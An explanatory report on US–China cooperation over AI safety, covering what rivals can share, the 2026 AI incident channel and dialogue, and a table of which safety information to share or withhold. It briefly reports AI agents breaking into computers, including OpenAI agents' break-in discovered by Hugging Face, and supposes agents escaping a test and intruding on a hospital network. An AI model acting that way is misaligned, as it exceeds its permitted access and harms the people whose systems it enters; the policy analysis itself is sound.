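Security does help inspection in one respect, because an inspector can't monitor every copy of a model if some have been stolen. If the developer keeps the weights in one data centre, inspectors only have to watch that data centre.

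### What can rivals safely discuss?

Researchers can cooperate on some safety problems without giving anyone access to a data centre. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) lists four risks of working with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

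"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares four areas of research: verification methods, procedures for handling AI safely, shared technical infrastructure, and evaluations. It finds verification and safety procedures the most suitable for cooperation. Both governments have to understand how an inspection device works before they can trust it, so neither gains much by designing one in secret. A procedure for responding when a model escapes from a test reveals little about how to build the model.

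Evaluations are harder to share because some involve knowledge that governments keep secret for good reason. Bucknall and colleagues single out tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some knowledge about even these tests is harmless to share, such as how many attempts they need. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 90% chance of missing it, while one who tries 300 times has a 5% chance. A US tester could explain this to a Chinese tester without revealing anything about weapons.

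The software that testers build around a model is riskier to discuss because it can make the model more capable. Two officials could agree to exchange "testing methods" when one meant statistics and the other meant this software.

### The US–China channel and dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in California in 2023 for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who were there said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. In November 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI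 out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Officials told the newspaper in May 2026 that alarm in both capitals about Claude Mythos had revived the idea of an emergency channel. If they were right, the talks are better evidence than Chen Yixin's article that the Mythos findings influenced Beijing's actions. But the newspaper quoted only American officials, and Xi had seemed to want a channel as early as 2023.

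#### What they agreed in September

Days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

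The Chinese foreign ministry called the second part the "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had agreed to use that term. The two accounts were otherwise similar and gave equally little detail. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

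Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese account linked to the state broadcaster, was more specific about what Beijing might want. Its article, carried in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, draws on people connected with the Chinese negotiators. The article proposes a common scale for grading risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for a side that fails to report. It also argues, sensibly, that nobody can learn how such incidents develop without a record of past cases.

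American specialists had narrower expectations. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

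#### What a useful warning would contain

Suppose a US developer's agents have broken into a Chinese hospital network. Chinese defenders would need to know, within hours, which internet addresses the agents are using, when they got in, what they have changed and how to stop them. A warning could be useful without revealing much about the developer's safeguards, because the defenders wouldn't need the model's name, the prompt or how the agents escaped.

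Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Details that would ruin a deliberate attack are more convincing than an apology. If Washington gives China the addresses and the means to shut the agents out, it gives up whatever it could have gained by sending them.

A developer also can't use the channel to warn about something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in only after Hugging Face reported it. If a developer then took the 15 days that California normally allows for reporting, the Chinese hospital would probably have found the agents itself and decided whom to blame.

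#### What came of the November round

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts. He expected them to exchange "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before their release.

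Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as producing mainly agreements to keep talking.

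The only specific result came from Bessent, who said the two leaders had agreed that a human must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this didn't appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be extremely hard because inspectors would have to see inside military command systems, which both sides protect even more carefully than AI laboratories.

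The main news reports from Shenzhen don't say that the incident channel has opened or that anyone exchanged testing methods. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin commentary that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. A picture caption in the commentary still said the next dialogue was set for November.

The rivalry continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's remote use of advanced chips, and Beijing objected. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan says that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent largely confirmed this, calling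 the US companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Sorting the five kinds of information

The table suggests how developers and governments could divide safety information if they wanted to reassure a rival without arming it.

| Kind | Better shared | Share under conditions | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Its general level of ability, with evidence that outsiders can check | Software flaws it has found, first with those who can repair them | Working methods of attack, such as a way to break encryption |
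| Where its safeguards fail | The type of failure and how often it happens | The exact wording, with a developer whose model has the same fault | Jailbreaks that still work |
| Test questions and methods | Statistics and rules for reporting results | Tests that both sides run on a model in protected hardware | Questions about weapons, and software that makes a model more capable |
| Incidents | The cause, once the developer has fixed it | Technical details, quickly, with the victim and its government | Faults that others could still exploit |
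| Security arrangements | The general standard that a developer meets | Evidence for inspectors under an agreement | Known gaps, decoys, and the names of staff with access |

The case for openness is strongest for incidents, because a rival that misreads one could retaliate. People disagree mainly about how binding the duty to report them should be. Yuyuan Tantian's article calls for consequences when a government doesn't report an incident, while Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A voluntary channel would be easier to set up, but either side could stop using it in a crisis, when it is most needed.

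Sharing what a model can do is more controversial. The rival no longer has to assume the worst, but it also learns what to aim for, and in a close race sharing may lead both sides to take more risks. The case for sharing is strongest when the rival could soon test the ability for itself, because secrecy would then delay it by only a few months.

A developer could share some safeguard failures without handing over its own list of jailbreaks. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a US red team can test those models directly. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the team can report the fault to the company that made it, as researchers do with software flaws. The company would learn nothing about Claude or ChatGPT from the report. But nobody can recall copies of published weights, so the repair would mainly protect people who use later versions.

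Specialists disagree most sharply about security arrangements. Those who want developers to reach SL5 aim to keep out even the most capable states, while Hendrycks and colleagues think a project that no rival can observe or disable would invite an attack. An inspection agreement might partly satisfy both. The developer could secure its weights as tightly as it liked and let inspectors confirm from the outside that its chips weren't training a forbidden model. But Hendrycks and colleagues would still want the rival to be able to disable the project if inspectors found such training.
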